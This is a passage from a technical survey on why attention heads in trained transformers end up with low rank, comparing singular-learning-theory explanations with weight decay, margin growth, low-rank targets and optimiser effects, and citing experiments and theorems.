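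Noise can bring gradient descent closer to posterior sampling. In Langevin dynamics, each small step of gradient descent on nL (with a correction for the prior) also adds Gaussian noise of the right size, and the weights eventually follow the posterior. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) uses this procedure to show that posterior sampling favors minima surrounded by a large volume of good weights. Langevin noise is equally strong everywhere, whereas the noise in ordinary training comes from the choice of mini-batches and can fade near rank-deficient weights. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) tunes the learning rate, batch size and any rescaling of the gradient so that the long-run distribution of the weights approximates a posterior, but an arbitrary training run need not use those settings.

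Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) make the strongest claim that the gap between stochastic gradient descent and the Bayesian posterior closes. In *Almost Bayesian*, they model the late phase of training as diffusion through a porous medium, in which degenerate regions of the loss surface strongly affect how the weights move. For reasonable settings, they derive a local steady state that is effectively a tempered posterior (one with a different weight on the data), adjusted for which regions the weights can reach. They report experiments on several models and data sets that support both the diffusion picture and the match with the posterior. But a local steady state describes how weights spread once they have settled somewhere, and doesn't determine whether training settles near low rank. The adjustment for reachable regions could matter a lot near low rank, since gradient flow from random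 weights can't reach exact rank deficiency in finite time.

Other evidence comes from the order of transitions during training. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, every transition observed during training led to lower loss and higher λ, as a posterior's transitions would as n grows. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, found a similar sequence in transformers that infer a linear function from examples in the prompt. With an intermediate variety of training tasks, the networks first behaved like ridge regression, a general method, and later specialised in the tasks they had seen. Carroll and colleagues explain this by a changing balance between loss and complexity, and their estimates of λ support the explanation.

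But stepwise growth from small weights also produces simple solutions first, and it requires no posterior. In the Bayesian account, the number of samples determines when more complex solutions appear, whereas in the diag(4, 1) example of gradient flow, the timing depends on the size of the initial weights and of the target's singular values. Varying the number of distinct samples and the length of training separately would help distinguish the two accounts.

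#### The problem "Opposing staircases"

In September 2026, Levine listed the relation between Bayesian selection and gradient descent as an open problem. He proposes starting with linear networks of several layers, where training from small weights passes a series of saddles and the loss falls in steps. The goal is to prove or refute the conjecture that a complexity measure similar to λ rises in steps as the loss falls.

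Part of the problem is defining that measure. The local λ is defined at a minimum, but near a saddle some weights have a lower loss, so the volume of weights that fit at least as well as the saddle doesn't shrink to zero. Levine suggests, as one candidate, counting only the weights whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below.

In the two-factor example with target diag(4, 1), this candidate gives an exponent of 1 at both the rank-0 and rank-1 saddles and 2 at the final minimum. Near each saddle, the loss differs from its value at the saddle by a quadratic form that takes both signs and involves at least three variables, so the region where the difference is within ε of zero has volume proportional to ε. Measuring the distance to the saddle's own function instead of the target gives the exponents for 2 × 2 products, which are 3/2, 2 and 2 for ranks 0, 1 and 2. The exponent then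 rises from rank 0 to rank 1, but only the logarithmic factor changes from rank 1 to rank 2.

### Measurements in transformers

Large networks require estimates of λ around the weights that training has reached. The usual estimator, which *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) applies to transformers, draws weights from a tempered posterior held close to the trained weights w* and computes

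λ̂ = nβ (average loss of the draws − loss at w*),

where β sets how strongly the loss constrains the draws. For small models with known answers, sampling can work well. In one reduced-rank regression where the exact value is 6, Liu and Suzuki obtained 6.33 with a related method.

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) estimates λ separately for each head of a two-layer transformer without feed-forward layers. The estimates were similar at first and diverged as the heads took on different roles. In the second layer, heads that followed simple rules, such as matching brackets, ended with low λ, and heads that had memorised many combinations of tokens ended with high λ. This supports λ as a measure of a head's complexity. But each estimate covers all of a head's weights, including the value weights,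 so a low λ doesn't show whether A has low rank. Wang and colleagues also caution that the trained weights may not be at a minimum, and they trust the order of the estimates more than their size.

The most detailed test of the estimator is *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026). It covers all 128 attention heads and 16 feed-forward blocks of the language model Pythia-1B at 154 points in training, on a task of closing nested brackets. Under standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When the sampler was kept close enough to the trained weights to prevent this, the estimate reflected only the prior. Ji and colleagues therefore restricted the sampler to a region where the predictions barely change. They also measured the change from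 the model's own predictions instead of the loss on the data, so that every checkpoint is an exact minimum of the measured quantity.

Inside that region, the estimate came almost entirely from ordinary curvature. At one setting in the middle of the range Ji and colleagues examined, fourth-order effects contributed only 0.032% of the typical estimate. The estimate in effect counted the directions steeper than a threshold, and the count kept growing as the threshold fell because the curvatures had no gap between steep and flat directions. A learning coefficient in the strict sense would be the value at which the count levels off, but they found no such value.

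Rank-deficient heads would differ from others in these fourth-order effects, because perturbing a pair of zero rows in K and Q changes A only through the product of the two perturbations. The measurements give no sign that such effects are important in Pythia-1B, but each measurement averages over many directions, so a few zero rows in some heads could go unnoticed.

A head's curvature also depends on the rest of the network. Ji and colleagues attributed 21% of the changes in total curvature between checkpoints to a component's own weights, and the rest to the weights before and after it. A falling estimate for a head is therefore weak evidence that its own attention matrix is losing rank. A more direct test would be to train heads on targets of known rank, compare the sampled coefficients with the formula of Varadarajan and colleagues, and check whether gradient descent favors the same ranks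 as the posterior.

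## Weight decay, margins and low-rank targets as other causes

According to Premise 4, trained attention has low rank only because of singular points. The most obvious alternative cause is weight decay, because most large language models are trained with it. Low rank could also come from the way training widens a classifier's margins, or from the task itself.

### Why decay on K and Q penalises the rank of A

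Weight decay adds (λ/2)(‖K‖² + ‖Q‖²) to the loss, where ‖K‖² is the sum of the squared entries of K and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Many pairs of K and Q give the same A, so the effective penalty on A is the smallest penalty among those pairs.

With one key weight and one query weight whose product is σ > 0,

½(k² + q²) = σ + ½(k − q)²,

so the cheapest pair is k = q = √σ, and it costs σ. For matrices, write A = USVᵀ, where U and V have orthonormal columns and S is the diagonal matrix of singular values. The nuclear norm ‖A‖_* is the sum of the singular values, and for every factorisation A = KᵀQ it satisfies

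‖A‖_* = tr(UᵀKᵀQV) ≤ ‖KU‖ ‖QV‖ ≤ ‖K‖ ‖Q‖ ≤ ½(‖K‖² + ‖Q‖²).

Every inequality becomes an equality when K = S^½Uᵀ and Q = S^½Vᵀ, with zero rows added if needed. The minimum of ½(‖K‖² + ‖Q‖²) is therefore the nuclear norm of A, so weight decay on the two factors is equivalent to a penalty of λ‖A‖_* on their product.

Suppose A is fitted to a target with singular values 3, 1 and 0.4, the loss is half the squared distance, and λ = 0.5. The best A keeps the target's singular directions, and each of its singular values σ minimises ½(σ − s)² + 0.5σ, where s is the target's value. The solution is s − 0.5, or zero if that is negative, so the three values become 2.5, 0.5 and 0. Every target whose two larger singular values exceed 0.5 and whose smallest is below 0.5 also gets a fit of rank 2. These targets form an open set, so the penalised problem has the bias that the proximity theorems rule out when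 there is no penalty.

Singular points don't cause this, because the set of permitted matrices has none when a = d = 3. The zero singular value comes from a kink in the penalty. Raising that value from 0 to t adds 0.5t to the penalty but lowers the fitting loss by only 0.4t − ½t². If A were a single trained matrix with ordinary decay (λ/2)‖A‖², the penalty would have no kink. Each singular value would shrink by the same factor, to 2, 0.67 and 0.27, and the rank would stay at 3.

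Weight decay also changes the saddles where K and Q share a zero row. Growing the two rows to length ε can still lower the loss by about σε², where σ is now the largest singular value of the gradient G, but it raises the penalty by λε². If σ is below λ, growing the rows no longer lowers the sum of loss and penalty, and training that comes close to such a point stays near it.

### The theorems of Kobayashi and colleagues

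The identity concerns the factorisation with the smallest penalty, and Kobayashi and colleagues prove two results showing that training finds it. At any critical point of the penalised loss, λK = −QGᵀ and λQ = −KG. Multiplying the first equation by Kᵀ and the second by Qᵀ gives KKᵀ = QQᵀ, which is the condition for the penalty to equal the nuclear norm. They also prove that K and Q are a local minimum of the penalised loss exactly when KKᵀ = QQᵀ and A is a local minimum of L(A) + λ‖A‖_* among the matrices of rank at most a. This second result holds for any differentiable loss L, even if the rest of the network trains at the same time.

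The other result is that, during training with weight decay, the matrix KKᵀ − QQᵀ shrinks like e^(−2λt), whereas gradient flow without decay would keep it constant. The two penalties therefore become equal exponentially fast as long as the weights stay bounded. Weight decay thus removes the conservation law that kept gradient flow away from shared zero rows. Reaching exact rank deficiency still takes infinitely long, and the approach can be slow near the threshold. In the example, the singular value of 0.4 decays only at a rate of about e^(−0.2t).

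Most language models train with AdamW, which shrinks the weights separately from the gradient step. The theory is weaker for AdamW, so the effect of weight decay on trained transformers has to be determined mainly by experiment. Kobayashi and colleagues show that if AdamW converges to small weights, it converges where training with an ordinary penalty of strength λε would, where λ is the decay strength and ε is a small constant in Adam's denominator. Their language models used ε = 10⁻⁸, so a decay of 0.1 would correspond to a penalty of only 10⁻⁹. But mini-batch noise keeps real training from converging, and the effective penalty is then closer to λ times the typical size of a noisy gradient.

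### Changing decay in attention alone

Kobayashi and colleagues varied the weight decay on the attention weights while holding it fixed in all other layers. They first tested this on a memory task, in which a two-layer transformer without feed-forward layers saw 20 pairs of tokens and had to recall the partner of one of them. Stronger decay lowered the rank of the query-key and value-output products. The difference between KKᵀ and QQᵀ also vanished faster, as the theory for gradient flow predicts.

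They then trained language models with 125 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of the Pile, a large text collection, following the GPT-3 recipe. In the layers they plotted (5, 7 and 9), the average rank of both products fell as decay rose, and the usual strength of 0.1 gave a noticeably lower rank than no decay. Vision transformers trained on ImageNet for 24 hours showed the same pattern when rank was averaged over all heads and layers. Only the decay differed between runs, so these experiments directly test whether decay lowers rank.

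The effect on performance was small. The table shows some of the language models' test perplexities, which have standard errors of at most 0.03.

| Feed-forward decay | Attention decay 0 | Attention decay 0.1 | Attention decay 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 11.92 | 12.02 |
| 0.1 | 11.72 | 11.67 | 11.70 |
| 0.25 | 11.63 | 11.52 | 11.58 |

A weight decay of 0.1 on the attention layers gave the best result at every feed-forward setting. Kobayashi and colleagues warn that low-rank attention can damage language models, but in these runs the damage appeared only when attention decay was above the usual strength. Weight decay on the feed-forward layers mattered more. Raising it from 0 to 0.25 lowered perplexity by about 0.4.

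Their evidence from existing models is less convincing. In LLaMA 2 (7 billion parameters) and a pretrained vision transformer, corresponding rows of K and Q have nearly equal norms, and the nuclear norm of A almost equals ½(‖K‖² + ‖Q‖²). But random matrices of LLaMA 2's shape, 128 × 4096, also come within about 1% of equality, and gradient flow would preserve that balance without any weight decay. The match shows that decay on these heads acts as a nuclear-norm penalty, probably from the first step, but it doesn't show how much decay has lowered their rank.

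### Replications and newer optimisers

*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) repeated the test in a more modern language-model set-up. Stronger decay again lowered the rank of the attention matrices, but the default decay left them close to full rank, unlike in the experiments of Kobayashi and colleagues. The paper also conjectures that lower rank helps a model adapt to later tasks, rather than being only a side effect.

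Weight decay can lower rank outside attention too. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori trained a network with two hidden layers of width 10 and found that stable rank fell, on average, as weight decay increased. Networks with several layers multiply their weight matrices, as attention does, so a similar mechanism could explain this result.

*Spectral Weight Decay* (Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov, 2026) penalised the nuclear norm of each weight matrix directly. Ordinary decay multiplies all singular values of a matrix by the same factor at each step, while this version subtracts roughly the same amount from each. In a LLaMA model with 257 million parameters, a penalty strength of 0.7 cut the mean effective rank by a factor of 2.17 compared with no decay and raised the validation loss by 1.10%. Applying the penalty only after pretraining gave a much higher loss at the same rank. A language model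 can therefore lose half its effective rank with a modest increase in loss, but these ranks are averages over whole weight matrices, so they don't show what happened to A in each head.

Muon, a newer optimiser, replaces each update with a matrix whose singular values are all about 1. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) compared it with Adam in the pretraining of a small chat model. The query, key and value weights kept a higher stable rank under Muon throughout training. *Spectrally Targeted Muon* (2026) suggests that this is because AdamW builds a matrix out of many low-rank steps, whereas Muon can write a full-rank matrix in one step. According to its experiments, Muon keeps the spectrum flat mainly by preventing the largest singular directions from dominating the update.

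Muon may also undo the nuclear-norm effect of weight decay. If the averaged gradient has full rank and keeps the same singular directions, Muon adds the same amount to every singular value at each step, and weight decay removes a fixed fraction of each. All the singular values then settle at 1/λ, whereas thresholding would set the small ones to zero.

Adam and Muon train the same architecture, so the model class and its singular points are identical, and the difference in stable rank must come from training. That difference is in the separate weight matrices, though, and doesn't determine the rank of KᵀQ. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) reports a related difference in behavior. Transformers trained with stochastic gradient descent on five "skips" generalised to a sixth they had not seen, while those trained with Muon did not.

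### Margins without weight decay

Low rank can also arise without a penalty on the weights if the loss keeps falling as the weights grow. Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023) analysed this case for one softmax head in *Transformers as Support Vector Machines*. The head takes a sequence and a query token z, and a fixed linear map v turns its output into a prediction of a label, +1 or −1. Each token x has a score, the label times vᵀx. The head outputs an attention-weighted average of the tokens, so the loss gets closest to its lower limit when nearly all attention goes to the token with the highest score.

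For softmax to put all its weight on one token x*, the gap (x* − x)ᵀAz has to go to infinity for every other token x. Any A with positive gaps achieves this if training keeps scaling it up. Tarzanagh and colleagues show that the direction in which A grows depends on the parametrisation. With separate K and Q, it tends towards the direction of the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm among those whose gaps are all at least 1. With one merged matrix, the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) replaces the nuclear norm.

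The difference can change the rank. Suppose d = a = 2 and three comparisons between tokens require A₁₁ ≥ 2, A₁₂ ≥ 1 and A₂₁ ≥ 1, while A₂₂ is free. The table gives the solution for each norm.

| Norm to minimise | First row of A | Second row of A | Singular values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear norm | (2, 1) | (1, 0.5) | 2.5 and 0 |
| Frobenius norm | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | 2.41 and 0.41 |
| Largest singular value | (2, 1) | (1, −2) | 2.24 and 2.24 |

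The nuclear norm gives rank 1, even if the three bounds change slightly. The last row is relevant to Muon. *Theoretical Analysis of Muon on Transformers for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) derives a rate for the margin relative to the largest singular value when Muon trains a merged attention matrix and the prediction weights stay fixed. A preference for a small largest singular value gives no reason to expect low rank, and in this example it leads to a completely flat spectrum.

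#### What the margin theorems assume

Tarzanagh and colleagues assume that every sequence has a single best token and that some A separates these tokens from the rest. Such an A exists for almost all data sets if d is at least as large as both the number of sequences and the sequence length minus one. Their nuclear-norm theorem describes the best weights within a bound on their norm as that bound goes to infinity, which is close to training with vanishing weight decay. It does not cover gradient descent. Their proofs for gradient descent cover only the merged matrix, where it can converge to a direction that is only locally best. In their experiments with separate K and Q, however, gradient descent did follow the nuclear-norm solution.

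Sheen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Regularization of Gradient Flow on One-Layer Softmax Attention*, proved the nuclear-norm result for gradient flow on separate K and Q without any penalty. The conservation law makes this plausible because, as K and Q grow without limit, their constant imbalance becomes negligible and the weights approach the factorisation with the smallest norm. The proof relies on strong assumptions. All tokens other than the best one must have equal scores, K and Q must be diagonal or start out aligned with the data, and the direction of A must converge.

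Tarzanagh and colleagues also show that with n training sequences, the solution has rank at most n for either norm, because only n query tokens impose conditions. This makes low rank in small experiments harder to interpret, since five sequences give a rank of at most 5 even with a merged matrix. In language-model pretraining, n is far larger than d, so this limit has no effect.

The margin explanation also requires long training. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) studies a merged matrix on a task where the model has to find a matching token and copy what follows. Its theorem shows the same kind of margin growth under squared loss, so the growth doesn't require cross-entropy. But the norm of the matrix grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Going from 10⁴ to 10⁸ steps doubles it, so traces of large random initial weights can stay visible for a very long time.

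The account probably applies to few heads in language models. Many heads spread their attention over several tokens, and the same context can continue in different ways, so the data are not separable in the simple sense the theorems use. Weight decay also stops the weights from growing without limit. Heads that copy a specific earlier token fit the theory best.

### A theory of the full spectrum

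*Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* (Boncoraglio, Erba and colleagues, 2025) predicts every singular value of a trained head in a simplified setting. The head is tied (K = Q), so A is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues. The tokens are independent Gaussian vectors, the value matrix is the identity, and the desired outputs come from a head of the same kind with a target matrix S₀, plus noise. Training minimises squared loss with weight decay. The theory describes the limit of large d, with the number of sequences growing like d².

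In this limit, the trained matrix has the same spectrum as

η · (S₀ + δZ − εI)₊,

where Z is a random symmetric matrix and the plus sign means that negative eigenvalues become zero. The number δ measures the noise from limited data, ε is the threshold that weight decay creates, and η is an overall scale. All three follow from the number of samples, the decay, the label noise and the target.

For example, let S₀ have eigenvalues 3 and 1, with all others zero, and let η = 1, δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.6. The noise spreads the zero eigenvalues over the range from −1 to 1 and moves the other two to about 3.08 and 1.25. Subtracting the threshold leaves 2.48 and 0.65, along with the 14% of noise eigenvalues that were above 0.6. Raising ε to 1 removes all the noise and gives the head rank 2, while at ε = 0 half of the noise eigenvalues survive.

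The last case shows that weight decay doesn't cause all of the rank loss in the tied model. Even without a threshold, a tied head loses half of the noise because it can't represent negative eigenvalues. This constraint is an edge of the model class, like those behind the exceptions to the proximity theorems. Heads with separate K and Q have no such edge, though Boncoraglio and colleagues don't expect them to behave very differently.

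The predicted spectra match simulations with Adam at d = 200. The theory also predicts that every head dimension above a certain value gives the same error, because weight decay leaves the extra rows unused. Above that value, the final rank then depends on the data and the weight decay, not on the head dimension, although the head dimension still determines which of the permitted matrices are singular points of the set.

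Boncoraglio and colleagues compared this model with a merged symmetric matrix under ordinary weight decay, on a target whose rank was 5% of d. The factorised head had a clearly lower test error at every sample size, even when each model used its best decay. Its preference for low rank helped because the target had low rank. Unlike the factorised head, the merged matrix could have negative eigenvalues, so the models differed in sign restriction as well as type of penalty.

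They present these results as claims with proof sketches rather than full theorems, and list their use of isotropic tokens and a single tied head as limitations.

### Low rank from the task and the data

The theory of Boncoraglio and colleagues predicts that when the eigenvalues of the target fall off as a power law, the trained head recovers them one at a time, largest first, as the amount of data grows. In some regimes, the learned spectrum also has a power-law tail, which resembles the gradual decline in the spectra of pretrained language models. The main claims extend beyond the regime covered by the proof sketch, where they rely on a conjecture and supporting simulations. If the theory holds for real heads, differences in rank between models could mostly reflect differences in what the heads have to learn.

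Low-rank data doesn't by itself produce low-rank weights. If the tokens have no component in some direction, ordinary gradient descent doesn't change the initial weights in that direction, and random initialization gives A full rank. Weight decay shrinks these unchanged weights toward zero. With the learning rates Kobayashi and colleagues used for their language models, a weight that receives no gradient would shrink over about 100,000 steps to about 0.4% of its initial size if the decay is 0.1, but only to 57% if it is 0.01.

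This removal of unused directions differs from thresholding, which removes directions that would improve the fit. Both effects lower the rank as weight decay increases, but only thresholding depends on the factorisation, since decay would also remove unused directions from a merged matrix. Kobayashi and colleagues kept K and Q separate in their transformer experiments, so their results don't show how much each effect contributes to the fall in rank.

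A task's minimum rank isn't a reliable guide to the rank that training reaches either. Garrod and Keating (2024), in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, studied classifiers that end in several linear layers and train with weight decay. For a product of L matrices with singular values σ, the smallest possible weight-decay penalty is a multiple of Σσ^(2/L), which is the nuclear norm for L = 2 and approaches the rank as L grows. Outputs of rank 2 can separate any number of classes, because the classes can be placed as points on a circle. Yet training often ends at a symmetric solution whose rank is one less than the number of classes.

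With ten classes and the same settings, some of their runs ended at this rank-9 solution and others at a rank-5 solution with a lower penalized loss. Garrod and Keating prove that if the weight decay is weak, there are high-rank solutions where no small change to the weights lowers the loss to second order. The set of these solutions grows as the network gets wider. A penalty that favors low rank can therefore fail to produce it, so finding a rank above the task's minimum doesn't rule out such a penalty. A single attention product has L = 2 and a convex penalty, so this example is mainly relevant to how attention interacts with other layers.

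Experiments on synthetic data can separate low rank inherited from the target from low rank caused by a bias, because the target's rank is known. With isotropic tokens and plenty of data, a head that only inherits its spectrum should reproduce the target's singular values, whereas thresholding should lower all of them by a similar amount, including the large ones. For real text, the target is unknown, so changing the training procedure while keeping the data fixed is more informative than inspecting one spectrum.

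### What each explanation predicts

The table lists what each explanation predicts for four changes to training. Merging here applies to heads with a = d, where it leaves the model class unchanged. "Deficit" means that the rank, exact or approximate, is below what the architecture allows. The entries for stepwise growth and gradient noise follow from the analysis of gradient descent near rank-deficient weights.

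| Explanation | No weight decay | Merge K and Q | Larger initial weights | Full-rank target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular points | Deficit remains | No change | No change | Deficit remains |
| Weight decay | Deficit disappears | Thresholding stops; unused directions still shrink | Little change after long training | Weak directions still vanish |
| Margins | Deficit remains if weights keep growing | Weaker preference for low rank | Deficit takes much longer to appear | Deficit possible if a low-rank A separates the tokens |
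| Low-rank target or data | Fit stays low-rank, but initial weights persist in unused directions | Little change | More leftover rank unless decay removes it | Deficit disappears |
| Stepwise growth | Deficit remains if training stops early | Steps disappear | Steps weaken or disappear | Deficit is temporary |
| Gradient noise | Deficit remains if noise is strong enough | Collapse disappears | Little change after long training | Weak directions can vanish |

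The column on weight decay has the best evidence from real transformers. Rank rises when decay falls, as the weight-decay account predicts, but Kobayashi and colleagues' experiments don't establish that the rank deficit disappears entirely. Their toy example provides the evidence for the last column. With a diagonal target of full rank, the singular values of the fit fell as decay grew, and the smaller ones vanished. The merging column is supported by the small margin experiments but not by language models.

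Comparing heads with a = d − 1 and a = d would test more directly whether singular points cause the low rank. For a head with a = d − 1, all layers of rank d − 2 or less are singular. Raising a to d makes most of them smooth points and changes little else. The spectra of the two heads should therefore differ if singular points are the cause, but be nearly the same if the cause is decay, margins, data or noise.
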